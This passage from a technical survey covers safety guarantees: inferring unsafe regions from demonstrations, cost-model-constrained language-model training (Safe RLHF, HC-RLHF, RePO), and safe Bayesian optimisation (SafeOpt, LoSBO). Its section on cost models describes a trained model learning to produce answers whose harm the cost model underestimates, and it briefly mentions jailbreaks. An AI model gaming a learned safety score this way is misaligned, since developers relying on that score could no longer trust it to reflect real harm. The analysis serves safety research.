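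Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 cells, which has about 33.5 million possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many remained consistent with the data.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the demonstrations | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using cheaper trajectories as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in two cells. More demonstrations could not have shown which of these cells are unsafe, because no task has a lower-cost route that passes through only one of them. More generally, without an assumption about the shape of the unsafe set, the method can prove unsafe only an outer layer no thicker than the distance the system can move in one step, since any route that goes deeper might be forbidden just for crossing that layer.

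### What all consistent constraints agree on

By assuming a shape for the unsafe set, the designer can draw conclusions about states that no trajectory visited. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) describes the unsafe set by parameters, such as the position of a line or the sides of a box, and considers every parameter value that fits the data. The guaranteed-safe set contains the states that are safe under all of these values, and the guaranteed-unsafe set contains those that are unsafe under all of them. In the warehouse, everything up to 3 metres is guaranteed safe, everything from 5 metres on is guaranteed unsafe, and the two metres between are undecided.

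To classify a state, the designer adds the requirement that this state is unsafe and runs the integer program again. If the program has no solution, the state is guaranteed safe. If it has no solution when the state is required to be safe, the state is guaranteed unsafe. If both versions have a solution, the state is undecided. The safe and unsafe labels are correct because the program considers every parameter value that fits the data, including the true one, so a label that holds for all of them is true.

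Each set therefore lies inside the corresponding true set, and the papers call both conservative. An underestimate of the safe set keeps a planner away from places that may be fine. But an underestimate of the unsafe set is dangerous for planning, even though it is cautious as an inference because it labels nothing unsafe without proof. If the true line is at 4.2 metres, a planner that avoids only the guaranteed-unsafe set may go 4.9 metres in.

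The proof fails if the assumed shape is too simple, because the true constraint is then not among the candidates. For example, if pallets stand 2 metres into the bay and the drivers steer around them, the straight-line assumption wrongly makes the pallets' position "guaranteed safe".

When the shape is unknown, the 2019 method starts with one box and adds another whenever no arrangement of the current boxes fits the data. In a test with a U-shaped obstacle that needs three boxes, two boxes could explain the first two demonstrations, and the method wrongly labelled some safe ground unsafe. The error disappeared after the third demonstration, which required a third box. Data alone can't show that there are enough boxes, since the demonstrations may never have come near some obstacle. Assuming too many boxes keeps the guarantee but may make the guaranteed sets small.

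### Uncertain goals and imperfect drivers

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) drops the requirement that the designer know the exact cost. The method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that a locally optimal solution must satisfy. Under these conditions, if a small change to a demonstrated trajectory would lower its cost, some constraint must block that change. The solver looks for cost and constraint parameters that together satisfy the conditions for every demonstration. A state is guaranteed safe only if it is safe under every combination that fits.

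The number of unknown cost parameters matters less than the range of behaviour they allow. In one example, the cost had two weights that could each be positive or negative. The demonstrations were then also consistent with a driver who wanted the longest possible path through an empty space, so both guaranteed sets were empty. With 20 weights that all had to be positive, the method recovered the safe and unsafe sets in full. In the warehouse, if the drivers might prefer long routes, we can't infer anything about the line from their avoidance of the 19-metre route.

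The guarantee that the inferred sets are conservative also requires demonstrations that are exactly locally optimal. For imperfect demonstrations, the solver minimises the error in the KKT conditions instead of requiring it to be zero. Chou and colleagues state that they can't generally guarantee conservative sets then, because the relation between a demonstration's extra cost and its KKT error is unknown. They report that the sets still tended to be conservative in practice, including in a test where people guided a robot arm in virtual reality. A designer who doesn't know the true constraint can't check whether the sets are conservative.

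The earlier method has a similar weakness, since it needs a correct limit on how much longer than necessary the drivers' routes can be. If the true limit is 15% instead of 10%, the shortest allowed route may be only 18.3 metres, so the 19-metre route may be allowed. In the warehouse this error affects only the guaranteed-unsafe set, because the drivers have been in the first 3 metres, which shows they are safe. With other shapes it can also affect the safe set. For example, if the designer assumes a single obstacle and the method wrongly concludes that it is on the left, the method will label everything on the right as guaranteed safe.

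### Planning through undecided ground

The guaranteed-safe set can be too small or too disconnected to contain a route to the goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) therefore assigns probabilities to the possible constraints. The method starts with a prior distribution over the constraint parameters, usually uniform, and removes every value that doesn't fit the demonstrations. If the line in the warehouse is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 5 metres, a route 3.2 metres deep is safe with probability 90% and one 4 metres deep with probability 50%. The planner can then look for the route that best meets its objective among those with at least a chosen probability of safety.

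These probabilities describe uncertainty about where one fixed line is, unlike those in a chance constraint. If the line is at 3.1 metres, the 3.2-metre route violates the constraint on every trip. The robot therefore has to learn on the way, so it updates the probabilities after each observation and switches to another plan if the current one turns out to be unsafe or too costly.

One simulation used a quadrotor carrying a payload of uncertain weight near an obstacle of uncertain size, and the planner sought the route with the fewest expected violations. It averaged 0.54 violations, compared with 1.30 for a planner that enforced as many randomly sampled constraints as it could and 9.10 for one that avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe set. The simulation drew the true constraint from the same distribution that the planner assumed, so the results don't show what happens when that assumption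 is wrong.

In a second simulation, a quadrotor crossed a maze using a laser sensor that detected obstacles within two metres, so it could avoid collisions without knowing the constraint in advance. Its average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner confined to the guaranteed-safe set. In a third, a robot arm reaching around a shelf hit a box that was not in its model. No single box was consistent with both the demonstrations and the contact, so the method added a second one and replanned.

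### Mixtures of safe policies

If the limit is a budget on cumulative cost, the designer may not need to know what the drivers wanted. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights and budgets. Suppose the features are the minutes per shift that the robot drives fast and the number of times it passes close to a person. One driver averages 2 fast minutes and 6 close passes, and another averages 8 and 1. If the robot copies each driver on half of its shifts, it averages 5 fast minutes and 3.5 close passes. Each of its costs is the average of the two drivers' costs, so if both drivers are within every budget, the robot is too.

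The same argument covers mixtures of any number of demonstrated policies. The safe set is therefore the convex hull of the demonstrated feature averages, the smallest convex set that contains them. A single policy with the same feature averages as a mixture is equally safe. But the argument doesn't show that the robot can safely average the drivers' actions. If one driver steers left around a pillar and another steers right, averaging their actions could steer the robot into the pillar.

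Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and costs would make every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe. A robot that averages 1 fast minute and 1 close pass looks harmless, but its policy is outside the hull because the data don't rule out a constraint against driving too slowly.

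In practice, the designer estimates the feature averages from a finite number of runs. With enough runs, the true cost exceeds its budget by more than a chosen tolerance only with a small chosen probability. The designer can instead shrink the hull to allow for the estimation error, which keeps the true cost within its budget with high probability but can be overly cautious.

In a simulated road intersection, Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, CoCoRL, learned from cars turning left and right and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe, even when the other drivers were more aggressive than in the demonstrations. It needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high rewards. When the optimiser found no policy in the hull, the car used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and received no reward. Methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which explain the demonstrations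 by a reward function without constraints, often broke the limits. The researchers suggest that a penalty learned for one task is the wrong size for another. CoCoRL itself relies on every demonstration being safe and on the designer choosing the right features.

### Constraints with a confidence level

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes a known reward and represents the constraint with a neural network. Training alternates between learning a policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to make the demonstrations more likely. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the goal is to find the smallest constraint that explains the experts' behaviour. In the warehouse example, this would put the line just short of 5 metres, which is the most dangerous of the possible answers.

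Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add a safety margin to the inferred constraint, much as a pessimistic cost estimate adds one to an observed cost. For each trajectory, a network outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that the trajectory counts as safe. Earlier methods used the mean of this distribution. At a confidence level of 90%, this method uses the value that has 90% of the distribution above it. If the distribution's two parameters are 9 and 1, roughly the weight of evidence for and against safety, the mean is 0.90 and the cautious value is 0.77. With ten times the evidence, 90 and 10, the mean is the same but the cautious value rises to 0.86. More demonstrations therefore allow a looser constraint, and if the resulting policy's reward is too low, the designer can collect more demonstrations.

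Subramanian and colleagues compared the method with four others on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. At a confidence level of 70%, fewer than 30% of runs broke the true constraint for each robot except in a pendulum task, where all the methods failed. In a separate test on a walking robot, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

The paper treats a violation rate below 30% as confirmation of the 70% confidence level, but that level is the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. If the learned constraint is slightly too loose, a policy that goes right up to it can break the true one on every run. The stated confidence also depends on a network's Beta distributions, which may be wrong, and the paper acknowledges in its appendix that the method can't guarantee that the policy will respect the true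 constraint.

### Better demonstrations and learned dynamics

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to learn more about constraints from safe demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a method for choosing which demonstrations to request. The method fits a Gaussian process to the points where demonstrations touch the constraint, finds the most uncertain point on a plausible boundary, and picks a start and goal whose best route should touch the constraint there. In the warehouse example, it would request a trip whose shortest route passes about 4 metres into the bay. In simulations and on a real robot arm, the method recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

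*DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies the rule about lower-cost trajectories to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses inferred constraints to train barrier functions, so their guarantees depend on those constraints being correct.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) also does not require known dynamics. Its method, CF-KKT, learns a dynamics model from the safe demonstrations alone and uses it to generate nearby trajectories with higher reward, which it treats as unsafe. The main earlier method that avoids exploration, ICSDICE, needs a second dataset from policies that may have broken the constraint. In simulations, CF-KKT led to safer behaviour than earlier methods of this type,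 with less data.

Errors in the learned model can produce wrong labels. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can make a sharp turn, training treats the route as forbidden, even though the drivers avoided it because it was impossible. CF-KKT also returns a single neural network instead of the set of all constraints that fit the data, so it gives a planner no guaranteed-safe set to stay inside.

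## Learned cost models in language-model training

People who drive a robot reveal its limits through their actions, whereas chatbot developers can ask people directly which answers are harmful. Because nobody can check every possible answer, developers train a second model on a sample of human judgements and use its scores as the cost. The cost of each answer is therefore an estimate, whereas in most of the budgets described so far the learner observed the true cost of each step and had to estimate the total.

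### Separate scores for help and harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to earn more reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model on the second. The cost model C predicts that people will find answer A more harmful than answer B with probability

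σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 5 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference, so comparisons alone cannot determine which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues therefore also had annotators label each answer safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to score unsafe answers above 0 and safe ones below.

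"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" aims for every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but describes no straightforward way to ensure this for all possible answers. It instead uses a constrained decision process in which the average cost plus a number d, chosen by hand, must be at most 0. The number d acts as a margin, so with d = 2 the average cost must be at most −2. After three rounds of the method on Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of answers that annotators called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

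### A margin during training and a test afterwards

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, calculate the margin from data instead. Their method, HC-RLHF,

1. splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out set,
2. trains the language model against a pessimistic version of the cost constraint,
3. lets the trained model answer the held-out prompts and scores the answers with the cost model, and
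4. returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the threshold.

The pessimistic constraint requires the average cost plus K standard deviations to stay below the threshold, with

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n.

Here B is the number of answers in a training batch, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.3 for a failure probability δ of 0.1. With B = 128 and n = 4,000, K is about 0.5. The final test adds only t/√n, or 0.02 standard deviations. The training margin is much larger because the optimiser repeatedly selects models that look good on small batches. Chittepu and colleagues found the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

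If the test fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. This outcome counts as safe under the theorem, and the developer can go back to the base model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm does not return a model whose average cost exceeds the threshold. It can return such a model only if the upper bound lies below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds however the training went, because the held-out prompts are not used in training. It does not cover repeated attempts after a failure. With δ = 0.1, the probability that a bad model passes within five attempts can be up to 41%, even with new held-out prompts each time. The printed algorithm also compares the bound to 0 instead of to the chosen threshold, which is correct only when the threshold is 0.

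Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They ran 30 trials on the smallest with δ = 0.1, and no trial returned an unsafe model. Every candidate passed the test, so these trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. If the trials were independent, a method that fails 9.5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of no failures in 30. They weren't independent, because they resampled the same data.

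Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF were each run once on Llama3.2-3B at five thresholds. Safe RLHF met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. An OpenAI model also compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts and found HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times. If the two models were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would arise about 6% of the time.

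### The guarantee covers scores, not harm

The theorem defines a safe model as one whose average cost, as computed by the trained cost model, is within the threshold. It does not cover harm as people would judge it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the difference explicit by assuming an unknown true cost function, which the learned one only approximates.

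Suppose a language model answers 1,000 held-out prompts with an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The 95% upper bound on the average cost is −0.2 + 1.65/√1,000, or about −0.15, so the model passes the test. If the cost model understates harm by 0.3 on average, the true average is +0.1 and the language model breaks the constraint. Testing more prompts would not reveal this, because the bound would only move closer to the measured average of −0.2. With a million prompts, it would be about −0.198. To cover the error, the designer would have to lower the threshold to −0.3, and the language model would then fail.

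The held-out prompts protect against a model that does well only on its training prompts, but not against one that has learned to write answers whose cost the cost model underestimates, because the same cost model scores the answers to both sets of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues describe this problem for reward models, where the learned reward can keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

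HC-RLHF also drops the safe and unsafe labels and trains its cost model only on comparisons, so a score of 0 need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful. In a later paper by some of the same researchers, which used a cost model trained the same way, the starting model's average cost was about 0. A threshold of 0 would then mean roughly "no more harmful on average than the starting model".

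In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared cost scores with expert judgments of a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's own cost model accepted only 94 answers as safe, and the experts judged 8 of these unsafe. It rejected most of the safe answers, of which there were at least 714. Pandit and colleagues attribute this largely to trigger words. For example, the cost model flagged a refusal to help steal government data, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". When they replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled answers, it accepted 786 answers, of which the experts judged 72 unsafe, about the same proportion (9%) as with the original cost model.

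The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the held-out set. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, break this assumption. On 120 jailbreak prompts, Pandit and colleagues' cost model rated 98 of the Safe RLHF model's answers unsafe, compared with 14 of the answers from a model trained with their method.

### Averages that hide harmful answers

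Even with a perfect cost model, a constraint on the average cost can allow harmful answers. If the costs in the example above are Gaussian, 42% of the answers have a cost above 0, although the average passes the test. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the very safe answer offsets the harmful one.

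Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The two costs become 0 and 5, and the average can be 0 only if no answer has a positive cost. Training optimises answers with costs of at most 0 only for helpfulness, and adds a penalty on cost for the others. The weight of this penalty never falls, whereas Safe RLHF lowers its penalty weight when the average cost is within the threshold.

The table shows results for two base models. The third column uses the cost model that also guided training. GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

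| Model | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought the average cost of Llama3.2-3B's answers far below 0, but 23% of the answers still had a positive cost. RePO reduced this share to about 9%. The share cannot reach zero because a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. RePO also caps the penalty weight, so it aims to meet the strict constraint but does not guarantee it.

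Pandit and colleagues reject per-answer constraints because these would force the optimiser to focus on the worst answer, which they consider brittle. They constrain the average instead, adding a penalty with a fixed weight whenever it exceeds the threshold. Their theorem limits the excess to ε if the penalty weight is at least R/ε, where rewards lie between −R and R. The weight should be at least 2R/ε, because a violation can raise the reward by up to 2R.

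#### Limiting the share of bad cases

A chance constraint lies between the two. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use one to keep a model safe while a developer fine-tunes it for a new task. Their method needs no cost model. They measure how much less likely the model has become to give each of 5,000 recorded safe answers, and they require that this drop exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the answers.

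Training needs a smooth constraint, so they replace the count with an upper bound on it. With the settings in their main experiments, the average of max(loss, 0) must be at most 0.005. If more than 5% of the answers had a loss above 0.1, those answers alone would push the average over this limit. The constraint is close to RePO's rectified average, with a small allowance.

Entesari and Fazlyab enforce the constraint with a condition borrowed from control barrier functions, which changes an update only when the update would push the model towards the limit too quickly. Because each update estimates the constraint from a small batch, they suggest adding a buffer to the estimate, which tightens the constraint by a margin the designer chooses by hand. They report that their method consistently outperformed earlier defences in tests with three models and three tasks, where half of the fine-tuning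 examples were harmful.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) compares average and per-example constraints in fine-tuning. Average constraints made refusals of unsafe prompts more likely overall, but the likelihood varied more between prompts than with per-example constraints.

#### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, which compares the new model's costs with the starting model's at every quantile, from the safest answers to the most harmful. RAD requires an average improvement of at least 10 across all quantiles, but it counts any quantile that got worse as zero. Suppose the starting model's costs on two prompts are 0 and 5, and the new model's are −30 and 15. The improvements count as 30 and 0, which average 15, so the constraint holds even though the worst answer has become more harmful. The paper notes that its guarantee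 holds only if no quantile gets worse, and reports that any worsening typically approaches zero by the end of training.

RAD can also give more weight to the most harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 97% of answers as safe for a version that counted only the upper tail of the cost distribution, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. This version's average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst costs were lower. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, an independent AI judge preferred this version's answers 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9%; the rest were ties. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

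Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, return to the average constraint but leave the language model unchanged. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers and the system picks the one with the highest reward minus a weighted cost. The method also takes the cost model's scores as given.

### Testing against human labels

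A guarantee about real harm requires some human verdicts in the test. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether the share of bad answers is below a limit, using many verdicts from an AI judge and a few from people. They use the human verdicts to estimate how often the judge flags harmful answers and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate from the same two kinds of data.

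Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. For a model exactly at the limit, the judge flags 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of answers. Feng and colleagues subtract a margin from this 14% to allow for sampling error, including uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With 10,000 judged answers and 500 human labels, of which 10 are "harmful", the margin for 95% confidence is about 2.3 percentage points. The model passes if the judge flags less than 11.7% of its answers, which corresponds to a true rate of about 2% harmful answers. Ten times as many judged answers would only reduce the margin from 2.33 to 2.26 points, because most of it comes from uncertainty about the judge's false alarm rate.

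The 500 human labels alone would do better here, since a standard test on them would pass a model with up to 3.4% harmful answers. Adding a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would raise that limit to just under 4%. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which adding the judge helps. The human labels also have to cover answers from the finished model, because training against a cost model can change which errors the cost model makes.

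## What the guarantees assert when the error bound is estimated

Two controllers with 99% safety guarantees can fail at very different rates. The 99% may refer to a single step or to a whole run, and it may apply to every function of limited complexity or only to functions typical of a chosen distribution. If any of the assumptions behind a guarantee is false, the guarantee no longer limits how often the system fails.

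### What the probability covers

A guarantee based on a learned margin must specify what is random, either the noise (the frequentist form) or the unknown function (the Bayesian form), and its scope, which can range from one state to a whole run. The table sorts some of the methods from earlier sections by these two criteria.

| What the guarantee concerns | Fixed function, random noise | Function drawn from a prior |
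|---|---|---|
| The error at one state | Split bound of Teutsch and colleagues | Interval of 2.58 standard deviations |
| The error at all states | Determinant form of β | Grid bound of Lederer and colleagues |
| The limit at one step | Chance constraints with a known model | Cautious control of Hewing and colleagues |
| The limit throughout a run | SafeMPC | Global check of Fisac and colleagues |
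| The expected total cost | OptPess-LP | Safe PSRL |

Conformal margins don't fit either column, because their coverage is an average over calibration sets and new cases.

A safety guarantee for one step is much weaker than the same guarantee for a whole run. If each step is safe with probability 99% and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 100 steps in 10 seconds. For the whole run to be safe with probability 99%, each step must be safe with probability about 99.99%.

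Without independence, the per-step probability is even less informative about the run. If every 100-step run contains exactly one violation, at a random step, each step is safe with probability 99%, yet no run is safe. If instead 1% of runs violate a limit at every step and the rest never do, each step is still safe with probability 99%, and 99% of runs are safe. Koller and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining safety as the probability that no step breaks a limit, however long the system operates.

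They also object to limits on expected cost because these allow arbitrarily large and frequent violations. If costs are never negative, though, violations can't be both at once, since at most a tenth of episodes can cost more than ten times the budget. That may not reassure a designer who worries about rare disasters.

### Why choosing a plan defeats pointwise bounds

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 candidate plans for the tank, and each plan's error bound fails with probability 1%. If the failures are independent, ten bounds fail on average, and the chance that none fails is about 0.004%.

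As with ensembles, a plan whose risk is underestimated looks better than it is, so the planner tends to pick plans whose bounds have failed. If each bound is 99% reliable, a planner that chose at random would pick such a plan only 1% of the time, but one that optimises could, in the worst case, pick one nearly every time. Similar plans usually have similar errors, which reduces the number of separate chances to fail but doesn't remove this bias.

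With a finite list of plans, the designer can make each bound stricter. For 1,000 plans and a total failure probability of 1%, each bound may fail with probability 0.001%. If the errors are Gaussian, the one-sided margin rises from 2.33 to 4.26 standard deviations. For a million plans it is 5.61, so the margin grows slowly with the number of plans. But a planner with continuous actions chooses among infinitely many plans, for which this correction gives no finite margin.

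A uniform bound solves the problem because a single event covers all states. If that event occurs, the margin is large enough for every plan, including one that an optimiser would pick to exploit an error. In the tank example with one measurement, using a uniform bound raised the Bayesian margin from 1.15 to 2.52 centimetres at 0.46 metres from the data. The formal assumption behind SafeMPC lies in between, requiring the bounds to hold jointly at a finite set of inputs at each step. Koller and colleagues satisfy it with a Gaussian-process bound that requires a limit on the RKHS norm.

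### A test of the conditional

Even a uniform bound for a whole run depends on assumptions. In a typical theorem, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if the function's RKHS norm is at most B, the noise has scale at most R and the kernel is correct. A designer who is 80% confident in these assumptions and sets δ to 1% can therefore be only 79.2% confident of safety from the theorem alone. Reducing δ to 0.1% raises this to 79.9%, so better evidence for the assumptions would help far more.

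The safety of SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015, depends directly on its error bound. SafeOpt tunes a system by trial, and an engineer might use it to decide how strongly the tank's pump should respond to a rising level. Each trial runs the real pump with one setting and returns a noisy score, such as the smallest gap between the water and the limit. SafeOpt looks for the setting with the highest score, but no trial may have a true score below a threshold, here 0.

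SafeOpt starts with at least one setting known to be safe and a Lipschitz limit L, which is the most the score can change per unit of change in the setting. A Gaussian process predicts the score of every setting. Suppose the prediction at a safe setting is 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 2, and L is 4 centimetres per unit. With β = 2, SafeOpt takes the score there to be at least 6 and treats every setting within 1.5 units as safe. With β = 4, it takes the score to be at least 2, and the range shrinks to 0.5 units. SafeOpt then tries the setting with the most uncertain score among the safe settings that might be the best or might extend the safe range.

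Fiedler and colleagues report that the theoretical β is often too large for SafeOpt to explore at all. Every implementation they know of instead uses a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested the consequences of this substitution in simulation.

#### The bound with β = 2

They first generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. On average, the function left this band for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The theoretical β for these functions is more than 10, because B alone is 10. The measurements also covered only a quarter of the tested range, and far from the data the band is about ±2, while the norm allows values up to ±10.

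The average hides large differences between functions. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible with an average of 2,727. The bound must therefore have failed on nearly all data sets for some functions and on hardly any for others. For an engineer with one particular system, the bound is more likely to be nearly always right or nearly always wrong than to fail on about 27% of data sets.

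#### Unsafe trials

In 10,000 runs of SafeOpt on one function, with β = 2 and a correct Lipschitz bound, 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. When β was computed with the determinant formula, using the true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01, no run did. When the same formula was used with a norm of 2.5, which is too low, 1,338 runs (13.4%) included an unsafe trial, compared with the 1% that δ allows.

That function was the worst of 100, and the table also gives the averages. LoSBO is an alternative algorithm described below. The last column shows how far the best setting found was above the threshold, as a share of the largest possible distance.

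| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

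With B set to 2.5, the average failure rate is below 1%, so checking only the average over functions would not have revealed a problem. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function it covers, and one function failed at 13 times that rate. This does not contradict the theorem, because functions with a norm of 10 do not satisfy its assumption when B is 2.5.

Even with the correct norm, the theorem allows 1% of runs to fail and none of a million did, so the bound is conservative. In 30% of runs, the algorithm never started exploring. Doubling the norm as a precaution raised this to 68%. A designer who doesn't know the norm can't tell which row of the table applies.

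An incorrect kernel has a similar effect. When the assumed length-scale was four times too long, SafeOpt again made unsafe trials, even with the determinant form of β. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. It reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function, and the average can't be higher than the worst case.

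### Replacing the norm with limits on slope and noise

Fiedler and colleagues respond by removing the norm from the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), assumes a Lipschitz limit L and a largest possible measurement error E. After a trial at setting x with measured score y, it adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ threshold.

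If the pump's measured score is 7 centimetres and E is 1, the true score is at least 6. With L = 4, every setting within 1.5 units of the measured one is safe. The proof needs only these two steps, and the guarantee involves no probability. The Gaussian process still determines which safe setting to try next, but an overconfident prediction can only waste trials. The designer can therefore tune β freely, even while the system runs.

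In the comparison above, LoSBO was safe in every run and performed better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. Both algorithms received a Lipschitz bound L calculated from the true function and raised by 10%, which nobody tuning a real pump would have. The test shows how LoSBO performs when its assumption holds, but not how hard it is to find L. LoSBO explored well in these tests, but there is no proof that it will eventually find the best reachable setting.

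If L is too low, the guarantee fails in the same way as before. If the pump's score can really fall by 6 centimetres per unit, a setting 1.5 units away may have a score of 6 − 9 = −3, which puts the water 3 centimetres over the limit. Trials can show that L is too low, for example if two settings one unit apart have measured scores that differ by more than 6 centimetres (L + 2E), but they can't show that it is high enough. Estimating L from trials doesn't solve this, because those trials would already have to be safe.

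In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that a slope limit L is easier to find than a limit on the norm. An engineer may be able to derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a norm limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply that L is similarly difficult to estimate, and that the noise limit is usually unknown too.

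An example from Tokmak and colleagues shows how steep the score can be near instability. Suppose the state starts at 1 and is multiplied by a at every step. After 100,000 steps, it is about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. If the score is the final distance from 0, a valid L is at least 100 million per unit of a. They use the example to explain large norms, but it is just as much a problem for LoSBO, which could move only a tiny distance from each safe setting. A slope limit is a good choice if the score changes gradually, and the user has to judge whether it does for each system.

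A smaller practical problem is that noise can push the measured score of a barely safe setting below the threshold, which could trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the noise limit E to avoid such false alarms, and did so in their tests. No finite E is valid for Gaussian noise, because it is unbounded.

LoSBO checks a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches the safe region directly and keeps the same guarantee. It has been tested on problems with up to ten parameters.

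### Estimating the norm from data

The other response keeps the norm but estimates it. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates random functions that match the measurements, up to noise, and have random bumps elsewhere. It averages the norms of these functions and adds an allowance for using a finite number of them. A neural network also predicts the norm, and the algorithm raises the prediction if it is below this total. In one example with a true norm of 1, this minimum was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

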